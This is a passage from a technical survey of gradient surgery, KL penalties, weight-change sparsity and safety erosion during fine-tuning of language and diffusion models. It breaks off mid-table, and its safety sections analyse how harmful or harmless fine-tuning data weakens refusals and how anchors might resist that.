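Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, their method reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. They consider exact opposition unlikely in practice because sampling small batches adds noise to the gradients.

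Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that PCGrad can end at any Pareto point, where neither loss can fall without raising the other. Where it ends may depend on where it started. Their alternative, CAGrad, begins with the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for the update d that gives the worst-off task the most progress:

maximize the smaller of ⟨r, d⟩ and ⟨a, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖.

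When c is below 1, d always has a component along the average gradient, and Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the average gradient is 1.5. At c = 0.5, CAGrad's update has strength 0.75, so the anchor slows the update, but it still moves toward the minimum that the developer asked for.

Later work questioned whether these methods are necessary. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses matched or beat the more elaborate methods on common supervised and reinforcement learning tests, provided training used the standard regularization and stabilization techniques from single-task learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022)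 found that special methods gave no better trade-offs between tasks than a plain sum with well-chosen weights.

The algebra makes this less surprising. With only two losses, collecting the terms of the PCGrad update gives

( 1 + k/‖r‖² ) r + ( 1 + k/‖a‖² ) a, where k = −⟨r, a⟩.

In the example this is 1.1r + 1.2a. Protecting the reward gives 1.1r + a, and protecting the anchor gives r + 1.2a. So each kind of surgery is a weighted sum whose weights change from batch to batch. For any one batch, a suitable pair of mixing weights produces exactly the same update, although *CORD* argues that a mixing weight can't selectively remove the opposing part of a gradient. Surgery adds an automatic rule for setting the weights.

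### A conflict that the whole gradient hides

These methods usually compute one cosine over all the weights. Suppose a model has two blocks of one weight each, the reward gradient is (4, −2), and the anchor gradient is (3, 2). The inner product is 12 − 4 = 8, the lengths are 4.47 and 3.61, and the cosine is 0.50. A test on the whole gradient detects no conflict, so the trainer adds the two gradients and gets (7, 0). But in the second block the gradients point in opposite directions, and the reward gradient cancels the anchor's entire correction.

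A stronger reward makes the conflict worse without making it easier to detect. If the reward gradient doubles to (8, −4), the cosine is still 0.50, but the update becomes (11, −2), and the second block now moves against the anchor. The anchor objective still improves by 29 per unit of step size, compared with 13 if the anchor acted alone, so a developer watching the anchor loss would think the trusted behaviour was better protected than before. If the first block mostly affects general fluency and the second affects refusals that appear in a few of the trusted documents, the model could be losing its refusals.

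Testing each block separately would reveal the conflict, and protecting the anchor in the second block gives an update of (11, 2). But smaller blocks produce more conflicts by chance. With one weight per block, two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs in about half the blocks, and the projection would needlessly delete about half of the reward's update. A sensible division depends on which layers and weights produce the behaviour.

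The same thing can happen across documents, because the anchor gradient is an average over them. A reward update that helps on 95 documents and hurts on 5 may have a positive cosine with the average gradient of all 100.

### How often reward and supervised gradients conflict

*CORD* recorded the two gradients in 2,741 small batches while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The cosine between them was negative in 1,322 batches (48.2 percent), which the paper offers as evidence that conflict occurs in agent training.

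Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about 50 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 1 point if the batches were independent. These gradients therefore conflicted, if anything, slightly less often than unrelated ones. The size of the cosine is more informative. Random directions in a space of 1.7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00002 in magnitude. Real gradients concentrate in far fewer directions, so their accidental cosines are larger, but a cosine of −0.2 would still be much stronger evidence of conflict than many tiny negative ones.

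The harm also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Adding the supervised gradient to the reward gradient changes the first-order progress on the reward by a fraction equal to

cosine × ‖a‖ / ‖r‖.

In one set of experiments on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the typical distillation gradient was about 1 percent as long as the reward gradient. Even if the two had pointed in exactly opposite directions, distillation would have reduced the progress on reward by only about 1 percent at each step.

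*Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Over 100 steps of joint training, the "conflict ratio" averaged 0.505, and its ten-step averages stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. The ratio can't be the share of steps with a negative cosine, because its ten-step averages would then be multiples of 0.1. It is presumably the share of weights that the two gradients push in opposite directions. Unrelated gradients would again give 0.5, so the figures look like a lack of any relationship, although the paper describes the conflict as persistent.

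Yuan and colleagues also compared the total weight changes in two publicly released models that had started from the same maths model, one trained with supervised training and the other with RLVR. The changes had opposite signs in 44.91 percent of the weights, again slightly less than chance. When the team kept only the largest tenth of each model's changes, disagreement fell to 7.1 percent, which they take as a sign that most of the conflict comes from small, unimportant changes. But most of this drop results from how they counted. They measured disagreement as a share of the weights that RLVR had changed most, and a weight could count as a disagreement only if its supervised change was also in the largest tenth. If the two selections overlapped by chance, they would share a tenth of their weights and have opposite signs in half of those, which would give 5 percent disagreement.

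The paper's accuracy figures show that the raw count of sign conflicts is a poor measure of damage. The supervised model averaged 44.2 percent on maths benchmarks and the RLVR model 44.6. Adding both sets of changes to the original model gave 47.8 percent, even though the changes had opposite signs in nearly half the weights and the supervised ones were about thirty times larger. Removing the small changes before adding them raised the score to 48.7. Interference may therefore have lowered accuracy somewhat, but far less than "severe sign interference" suggests.

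### Why reward gradients may interfere less

Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why learning one task by reward disturbs other tasks less than learning it by imitation. In GRPO, the advantages within a group of responses add up to zero. Any part of the gradient that all the responses share therefore cancels, and only their differences from one another remain. For two tasks i and j, the expected inner products satisfy

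supervised: | inner product | ≤ Mᵢ Mⱼ,

reward: | inner product | ≤ Vᵢ Vⱼ.

M² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of a demonstration's log-probability. V² bounds the average squared deviation of each response's gradient from its group's mean. The team measured a length of about 7.1 for the supervised gradients and about 0.01 for the deviations.

These bounds show that reward gradients are small, but two small gradients can still point in opposite directions. The measured cosines are better evidence that the gradients point in unrelated directions. Between maths and science, the cosines were about 0.1 for supervised training and 0.001 for reward training. Sampling noise could account for some of this difference, since it makes estimates of two gradients look less alike than the gradients are.

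The results on actual tasks fit the theory well. Reward training on the four subjects in sequence raised logic accuracy from 31 to 43 percent, whereas supervised training in sequence had reduced it to 9 percent. Reward training on a single subject improved the other three by 2.3 points on average, while supervised training lowered them by 5.1.

All these comparisons are between tasks learned by the same method, so they don't measure whether a reward gradient conflicts with a supervised anchor. The same derivation gives a bound for that case, V × M, which is about 0.07 with the team's figures. The anchor gradient's squared length is about 50, so at equal weights a single reward step could barely slow the anchor, while the anchor could easily overwhelm the reward. On this account, the danger to the anchor comes from many small reward steps in the same direction.

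### Which gradient each method protects

Most methods that combine reward and supervised training protect the reward. The main recent exception is *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which protects a safety anchor, but it uses two supervised losses and no reward.

| Method | Supervised loss | Response to conflict | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORD | Match a copy of the model that has read advice | Project the supervised gradient | Household tasks up 1.5 to 15.9 points; shopping up in two of three cases |
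| GTA | Imitate the correct label in a first guess | Drop the supervised loss for that step | 61.6% on film-review sentiment, against 58.6% for GRPO and 60.7% for supervised training |
| CGL | Imitate demonstrations after failed attempts | Project the supervised gradient | 82.3% of steps correct, against 81.5% for GRPO; forgetting of 0.02 points, against 0.62 |
| SafeGrad | Match the original model on safety prompts | Project the user's task gradient | 4.0% harmful responses, against 22.8% for simple mixing |

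Protecting the reward makes sense when the supervised loss is only there to help the model learn the rewarded task, but much less sense when the loss is an anchor meant to counteract the reward. At the start of reward training, the model already fits the trusted text, so the anchor's average gradient is close to zero and its direction in any one batch is mostly noise. Once training has moved the weights by δ, the anchor's negative gradient is roughly −Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the anchor loss. Its inner product with δ is −δᵀHδ, which is negative whenever the movement has made the model worse on the trusted text. If the reward is still pushing the weights in the direction of δ, the two gradients conflict because the anchor is working, and projecting the anchor's gradient would remove exactly the part that resists the drift.

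*GTA* goes further and drops the supervised loss whenever the inner product is not positive. If the signs are close to random, this skips the supervised loss on about half the steps. Supervising the guess clearly helped, since accuracy on film reviews fell from 61.6 to 57.4 percent when the team trained the guess by reward as well. But this comparison doesn't test the conflict rule. The method also applies the two losses to different tokens, which reduces direct competition, though both losses still act on the same weights.

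*CGL* calls the reward gradient its anchor because reward training causes less forgetting than supervised training. Adding the supervised loss to GRPO left 0.57 points of forgetting. Using demonstrations only after failed attempts and projecting their gradient reduced this to 0.05. The projection compares two gradients from the new task and uses no data from the old apps. It therefore guarantees first-order progress on the new reward, but any benefit to the old apps is indirect. GRPO also included a KL penalty in these experiments and collapsed without one, so much of the protection may have come from that penalty.

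### How much of the gain comes from projection

*CORD* has the most detailed comparison of ways to combine the gradients. It adds projection to three existing training methods and leaves everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 3-billion-parameter model completed.

| Training method | Household, plain sum | Household, reward protected | Shopping, plain sum | Shopping, reward protected |
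|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| SDAR | 73.8 | 77.7 | 60.7 | 64.6 |

The gains are hard to attribute to projection. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper's error ranges cover only repeated tests of the finished model. Protecting the reward gradient multiplies its weight by 1 + |cosine| × ‖a‖/‖r‖, so where the supervised gradient is only 1 percent as long as the reward gradient, projection changes the update by at most about 1 percent. A change that small can still alter the outcome of a long training run, but so can a different random seed.

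The largest gain, 15.9 points, is also the least convincing. According to the paper's appendix, the distillation gradient in GRPO+OPSD does not depend on the copy of the model that is given the advice. It pushes up the probability of whatever token the model sampled. On fresh samples these pushes average out to zero, as they do when a trainer puts the k1 estimate of KL in the loss. The distillation gradient was therefore mostly noise, and the plain sum scored below the 71.3 percent that GRPO reached without distillation. Removing part of the noise may have helped, but it would be surprising if that alone added almost 16 points.

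Protecting the distillation gradient instead can have a much larger effect, because it multiplies that gradient's weight by 1 + |cosine| × ‖r‖/‖a‖, where r is the reward gradient and a is the distillation gradient. If the distillation gradient is 1 percent as long as the reward gradient and the cosine is −0.1, its weight rises elevenfold. If a developer gives an anchor a small weight, protecting it largely overrides that choice in every batch where the gradients conflict.

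On the shopping task, the best rule depended on the distillation weight.

| Rule | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Protect reward on conflict | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Protect distillation on conflict | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Protect distillation always | 38.9 | 62.1 |
| PCGrad | 63.1 | 58.9 |

The "always" rule removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the distillation gradient even when the two agree, so it discards useful progress. That could explain the drop to 38.9 percent, but not why the same rule did best at the higher weight. In another test, which continued training from one saved household model, the plain sum did best with 128 responses per batch, at 61.8 percent, and worst with 64 under a different way of averaging the tokens. Because the ranking changes with the training settings, these results don't support a general rule about which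 gradient to protect. They agree with the older finding that the choice of weights matters at least as much as gradient surgery.

### Gradient surgery for safety

*SafeGrad* addresses the case where a company lets customers fine-tune its model and some of a customer's examples teach it to comply with harmful requests. At each step, the method computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from the company's 100 trusted safety examples. The safety gradient pulls the model towards the original model's full next-token probabilities on the safety prompts. If the two gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

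Here the cosine changes steadily with the data, as it should if it measures a real opposition.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task and safety gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

This is far better evidence of conflict than a count of negative signs near 50 percent. The practical results follow the same pattern. In its main test, *SafeGrad* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, replacing a varying share of them with harmful ones. With 5 percent harmful data, the model gave harmful responses to 3.1 percent of test prompts when the safety examples were simply mixed into the customer's data, and to 3.3 percent with surgery. With 25 percent harmful data, those rates were 37.5 percent with mixing and 4.2 percent with surgery. Accuracy on the customer's task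 averaged 93.7 percent with surgery and 94.2 percent with mixing.

Those two methods differ in more than projection. With simple mixing, about one in eleven training examples is a safety example, while *SafeGrad* gives a safety batch equal weight at every step and uses a richer loss. Projection to protect the anchor amounts to raising the anchor's weight, so isolating its benefit would require a comparison with a plain sum that has a well-tuned safety weight.

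The cosines also suggest that a test on the whole gradient would fail when less than about 7 percent of the data is harmful. A straight line between the first two values crosses zero at that point. Below it, the average customer gradient agrees slightly with the safety gradient, even though the gradients from the harmful examples do not. Small batches help because one harmful example in a batch of ten may still produce a visible conflict, which the harmless examples in a larger batch would tend to hide.

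A reward that favours unsafe behaviour could conflict with a safety anchor just as strongly, but none of the four methods tests whether it can protect trusted data against a reward gradient. Even if applied to that conflict, projection would preserve only the anchor's first-order progress on the safety examples in the current batch. The reward could still move the model in any direction that doesn't conflict with the gradient from those examples, including towards harmful behaviour that the 100 examples don't cover.

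## Layers and weights

A KL penalty depends on a model's weights only through the probabilities the model assigns to outputs on the training prompts. Two sets of weights that assign the same probabilities there get the same penalty, even if they behave very differently on other prompts.

### What a weight change costs

Let δ be the change in the weights since the reference model, and let g be the gradient of a response's log-probability at the reference weights. For a small change,

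log π(y | x) ≈ log π_ref(y | x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the log-probability. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the average of log π_ref − log π over the reference model's responses, so it is about −E[g]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[H]δ. The average of g is zero because probabilities always add up to one, and for the same reason the average of H is −E[ggᵀ]. That leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E[ ggᵀ ].

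F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. The usual KL, with the trained model first, is also approximately ½δᵀFδ for a small weight change δ. Since δᵀFδ is the average of (gᵀδ)², where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability, this KL is about half the mean squared change in that log-probability.

In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), changing the first weight by 0.01 gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005 nats. Changing the second by 1 gives the same KL, ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. The difference between the weights is even larger when the same reward push acts on both. The penalty gradient is −βFδ, so at β = 0.1 the penalty balances a steady push of 0.001 on each weight when the first has moved by 0.0001 and the second by 1.

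The penalty is therefore small for changes that hardly affect outputs on the training prompts, however much they affect outputs on other prompts. Suppose that F is diag(0.01, 10) on requests for dangerous help, which the training set lacks. The change of 1 in the second weight then shifts the model's answers to those requests by about 5 nats. The approximation is rough for a shift this large, but the penalty is still based on the 0.005 nats from the training prompts.

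The KL penalty also may not return the weights to their starting values. Suppose outputs on the training prompts depend only on the sum of two weights in different layers. If the reward raises the first weight by 1 and the penalty then acts alone, it lowers both by 0.5, leaving them at +0.5 and −0.5 relative to where they started. Outputs on the training prompts return to normal, but the difference between the two weights is still shifted by 1, so any answer that depends on that difference is still changed.

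In practice this freedom may matter less than the algebra allows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks, either by reward without a KL penalty or by imitation, and measured how much the models forgot. KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on unrelated tasks. A fitted curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in language models. So behaviour on one set of prompts tends to shift along with behaviour on others. But the forgetting score for language models came from general benchmarks, which would barely change if a model lost a rare refusal. In InstructGPT, even a very strong KL penalty did not repair the benchmark losses, which is also evidence against relying on this link.

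In the image classifier, the size of the weight change, weighted by a Fisher matrix from the old task, accounted for only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. This measure should track the divergence on the old task when the changes are tiny, so the weights had probably moved too far for the approximation to be accurate.

### Sparse changes and rounding

If most weights stayed the same during fine-tuning, there would be less reason to worry about directions in which weights can change with little penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training. They found that 68.5 to 96 percent of weights were unchanged after what they class as reinforcement learning, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The changes were spread across nearly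 every weight matrix to a similar extent, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed.

Their list mixes two kinds of training. The highest figures, 95.2 and 96.0 percent, came from preference training on fixed pairs of responses. The four models trained on rewards for their own responses ranged from 68.5 to 86.0 percent.

A KL penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. In a controlled GRPO run, 69.8 percent of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. Whether the training text resembled the model's own mattered more. Training one model to imitate its own correct answers left about 90 percent of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged.

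Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models, one on preferences and one with rewards, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on the tests as the fully trained versions, and more than 90 percent of their weights matched. The researchers concluded that training changes a small subnetwork and leaves the rest essentially untouched.

Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models by GRPO without a KL penalty. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99 percent of the stored values stayed the same.

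Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.000003. A stored weight changes only when the movement exceeds about 1/256 of its size, so a weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Trainers normally keep a more precise copy in which small movements accumulate, so rounding delays the changes but doesn't erase them. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

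The share of weights reported as unchanged also depends on how researchers count them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.001 could change by 1 percent and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and found 53.8 percent of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a reward-trained maths model. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to the same model and found 77.4 percent unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that roughly 98 percent of the weights changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including the reward-trained one.

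These results undermine the claim that reward training leaves most weights unchanged, but it still changes fewer weights than supervised training does. With the stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reward training, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised training. Part of that gap presumably comes from the lower learning rates that reward training needs to stay stable.

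The changes also fall in similar places across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five reward-trained models that shared a starting point but used different data and methods. In one middle layer, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up 55 to 60 percent of those that changed in either, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. They then rearranged the weights of certain layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others, which is good evidence that the original arrangement of the weights influences where the changes fall.

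Their explanation uses the Fisher matrix, F. If one update shifts the model by at most K nats, and F is at least μ in every direction the update uses, the weights can move by at most about √(2K/μ). With K = 0.005 and μ = 0.01, as above, they can move by 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that reward training drifts into directions where F is small. Measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation, so they used the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix as a stand-in for sensitive weights. Reward training changed these less often than chance would predict. But rounding also hides the most movement in large weights, so it may explain part of this result too.

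If only a few weights change, it doesn't follow that only a few behaviours change, nor does this explain the sparse token shifts the Alibaba team measured.

### Which layers carry the change

Reward training changes nearly every layer, but some contribute more to the result than others. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) copied the weight changes from reward training into the original model one block of layers at a time. The middle layers gave the largest gains in reasoning, while the bottom and top layers gave less, even where their weights had changed more. In models that also process images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found the gains in the middle-to-late layers. Freezing the late layers during reward training eliminated the gains.

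The effect of reward training on the output layer is less clear. Wu and colleagues found that reward training seldom changes this layer, while supervised training changes it a lot. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports a slightly larger maximum shift there after reward training than after one form of supervised training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the output layer reaches its final amount of change before any other part of the network. A layer can change early but only slightly, so these findings are compatible, though they give no simple rule for where an anchor should act.

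Wu and colleagues also compared the weight changes in pairs of models trained by reward for the same kind of task, and found that the two models' changes were almost perpendicular within each layer. Together with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, this suggests that separate runs change many of the same weights but in unrelated directions. Blocking the directions that caused a problem in one run might therefore not prevent the same problem in the next.

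*Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement*, an ICML 2026 paper, is relevant here but does not concern reward training. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. It found that prompts that are harder to understand mostly drive updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which response is better affects the upper layers. Adjusting the pace of learning separately for the two effects improved on ordinary DPO by 4.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions. Because DPO builds the reference model into a single loss, the two effects are not separate reward and penalty gradients.

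*Alignment is localized* is a small study of Llama 3.2 1B with 80 response pairs. It swapped activations between the base model and its instruction-tuned version, one layer at a time, and found that the middle layers had the most effect on which response the model favoured. Activations in a middle layer include the effects of every earlier layer, so the result doesn't locate the weights that training changed.

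### Averaging layers to recover lost skills

An older remedy acts on the weights directly. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for ways to recover the reading comprehension, translation and common-sense skills that a model loses when it learns from human preferences. The simplest method did best overall. They averaged the weights from before and after training,

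θ_avg = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after,

and got a better trade-off between reward and lost skills than with nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes. They reached similar conclusions when they compared averaging with a KL penalty. Training on old pretraining text, up to four times as much as the new data, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

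The Fisher approximation suggests why. Averaging with α = 0.5 halves every weight change, which cuts the divergence to a quarter but only halves any reward gain proportional to the change. This applies on every prompt, including those that neither the KL penalty nor an anchor covers, as long as the changes are small.

The effect of averaging varied by layer. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old skills, perhaps because both rely on the same basic features of language. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into parts and chose a separate α for each, which improved the trade-off further. In most of their experiments, they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses and then trained the language model to imitate it, so the reward determined the training text but the gradient came from imitation. They also tested the method with DPO and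 with ordinary reward training.

None of these studies measures the reward gradient and the penalty gradient separately in each layer, and no other published work appears to do so. It would be simple to compute both gradients on the same batch and record their lengths and the angle between them in each layer. The measurements would have to continue throughout training, because the penalty gradient is zero in every layer at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical.

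### How an orthogonal update can drift

Safety behaviour seems to depend on few directions in weight space, so a random update would barely move the weights along them. In a model with a billion weights and a hundred sensitive directions, those directions would account for only about a ten-millionth of the update's squared length. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require fine-tuning to conflict with safety at the start.

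Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its loss L, and the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the total movement is about

−t ∇L + ½ t² (∇²L) ∇L,

with both derivatives taken at the starting weights. The first term can be perpendicular to every safety-sensitive direction while the second is not.

For example, let x be a weight that improves the new task and s one on which refusals depend. Both start at zero, and the loss is −x − 0.1xs. At first the push on s is zero, since it equals 0.1x. As x rises, the push on s rises too, because a change in s now helps the task. After time t, x is about t and s is about 0.05t². If the Fisher value for s on safety prompts is 100, the divergence there is

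½ × 100 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125 t⁴.

That is 0.0000125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.125 nats at t = 1, so training ten times as long does ten thousand times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove that early in training the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time if a few sharp directions contain the safety behaviour, the first update barely moves the weights along them, and the curvature of the loss bends later updates towards them.

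The degradation they call inevitable is inevitable only if the third condition holds, which they did not measure because it would have taken too many resources. Their experiments support the first condition and show that the damage depends heavily on the data. They trained two small models on fixed datasets and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA, in the table, trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

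| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Llama stayed as safe as before after LoRA training on summaries or maths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning inevitably makes models less safe. Springer and colleagues also calculated δᵀFδ for each finished model, with F computed from safe responses to harmful prompts. When they trained all the weights, the score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Because the score uses the total weight change at the end of training, it can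 test whether movement in sensitive directions does harm, but not whether the weights moved in those directions from the start or only later.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds some evidence that the sensitive directions change. In its experiments, harmless fine-tuning concentrated the sensitivity of safety behaviour in late layers, where the network turns its internal recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Safety also collapsed, and a few conflicting examples did not explain the collapse. A gradient projection that protects a fixed set of directions could therefore become outdated during training.

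A supervised anchor on safety prompts nearly stops the drift in the example. At a weight of 1, it pulls s back with strength 100s. When x reaches 1, this pull balances the push of 0.1 at s = 0.001, and the divergence on safety prompts is 0.00005 nats instead of 0.125. A KL penalty on the task prompts has almost no effect if the Fisher value for s is only 0.01 there. At β = 0.1 and s = 0.05, it pulls s back with strength 0.00005 against a push of 0.1.

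Both sets of safety experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The argument about curvature applies to any smooth objective, including expected reward, but the damage grows with the fourth power of the distance the weights move. If reward training moved the weights a tenth as far in the example, the damage would be ten thousand times smaller.

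## Denoising steps in image generators

An image generator applies the same weights many times to make one picture, removing a little noise each time. The reward and the penalty both act on all these denoising steps, but their strength at each step depends on how noisy it is.

### From noise to a scored image

A diffusion model starts from pure noise. At each step, the network takes the current noisy image and the prompt and predicts the mean μ of a slightly cleaner version. The sampler then adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Early steps determine the rough layout, and later steps fill in the detail.

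A flow model instead predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which the image should change. On the usual straight path, the noisy image is (1 − t) times the finished image plus t times pure noise, and t runs from 1 down to 0. This process is deterministic, so a policy gradient has no probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO therefore adapts GRPO to flow models by adding noise at each step and correcting the velocity to keep the distribution at every noise level the same, as *Flow-DPPO* (2026) explains.

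Each denoising step now resembles the choice of a token, and most methods give every step the same advantage A, computed from the finished image. In a single sample, the gradient on each coordinate of a step's mean is about A/σ, so it is ten times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a paper on training robot controllers built on flow models, reports that low-noise steps dominate the update unless the trainer gives noisier steps more weight.

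*DenseGRPO* (2026) gives each denoising step its own reward. It completes the image deterministically from the states just before and just after the step, scores both results and uses the difference as the reward. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the step's reward is 0.15.

### What a shift costs at each step

Suppose the trained and reference models take a step with means μ and μ_ref and the same variance σ² in every coordinate. The log-ratio of their probabilities for the next image x is

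( ‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ‖² ) / (2σ²).

When the trained model draws x, the noise adds equally to both squared distances on average. What remains is the squared distance between the means, so with Δμ = μ − μ_ref the local shift is

KL = ‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²),

as in *Reward Score Matching* (2026). Moving the mean by 0.1 costs 0.005 nats when σ = 1 and 0.5 nats when σ = 0.1. For a given movement of the mean, the noise schedule alone decides which steps the penalty protects.

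The noise schedule also determines how far the reward can move the mean at each step. When the mean has shifted by Δμ, the KL penalty pulls it back with strength βΔμ/σ², so a steady reward push g moves it by σ²g/β before the two balance. With g and β both at 0.1, the mean moves by 1 at σ = 1 but only by 0.01 at σ = 0.1. *DenseGRPO* tunes the noise separately for each step to improve exploration. This also changes how much the KL penalty protects each step, since doubling σ cuts the penalty on a given shift to a quarter.

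Within a step, the penalty depends on the total squared change, not on where in the picture the change occurs. Changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each adds the same penalty as changing a single value by 1.

Flow-GRPO sets σ = a√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives a penalty proportional to

((1 − t)/t) ‖v − v_ref‖².

The weight in the exact penalty is 9 at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, and 0.11 at t = 0.9, when it is mostly noise. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists the same weight among three options for estimating a flow model's likelihood, but uses one that adapts during training. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the weight in their penalty to 1. This removes the 81-fold difference between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, so compared with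 the exact penalty, theirs moves protection from the late steps to the early ones.

### Penalizing the path or the picture

Developers usually care about the finished images, but they can't easily compute the divergence between two models' image distributions. They use the sum of the step penalties instead, as Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) explain in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. By the chain rule, that sum is the divergence between whole denoising paths, which also splits as

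KL(paths) = KL(images) + E[ KL(paths to the same image) ].

The last term is never negative, so the path divergence is an upper bound on the image divergence. A small path divergence therefore limits how common a rare kind of image can become. But the penalty also increases with changes that do not affect the finished image. Suppose a process has two steps, each with σ = 1, and training moves the first mean by +1 and the second by −1. The final distribution is unchanged, but the path divergence is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 nat.

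*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* concludes from this that the usual velocity penalty controls the image distribution only indirectly. The paper also shows that the optimal model keeps the reference model's paths to each finished image, so an exact optimizer would not use any of its permitted divergence to change those paths. Even then, a small β would let the model concentrate on a few high-reward images.

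The paper's remedy, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), keeps the velocity penalty and adds a reward that depends on the other images for the same prompt. In the main version, an image's reward is its average distance from the trained model's other images minus its average distance from the reference model's images. Suppose a prompt allows two kinds of image, with distance 1 between images of different kinds and 0 between images of the same kind. The reference model makes each kind half the time, but the trained model makes the first kind 90 percent of the time. An image of the first kind gets a reward of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and one of the second kind gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The reward pushes the model back towards an even split, where both kinds get zero.

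A second version compares the mean and spread of image features with those of the reference model. A third rewards each image for looking different from the others. The team tested all three on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rewards: GenEval, which checks for the right objects, counts, colours and positions, and a test of whether the image contains the requested text. The table compares models when they first reached a score of 0.96. Drift is the distance between the image features of the trained and original models.

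| Training | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | Text drift | Text diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
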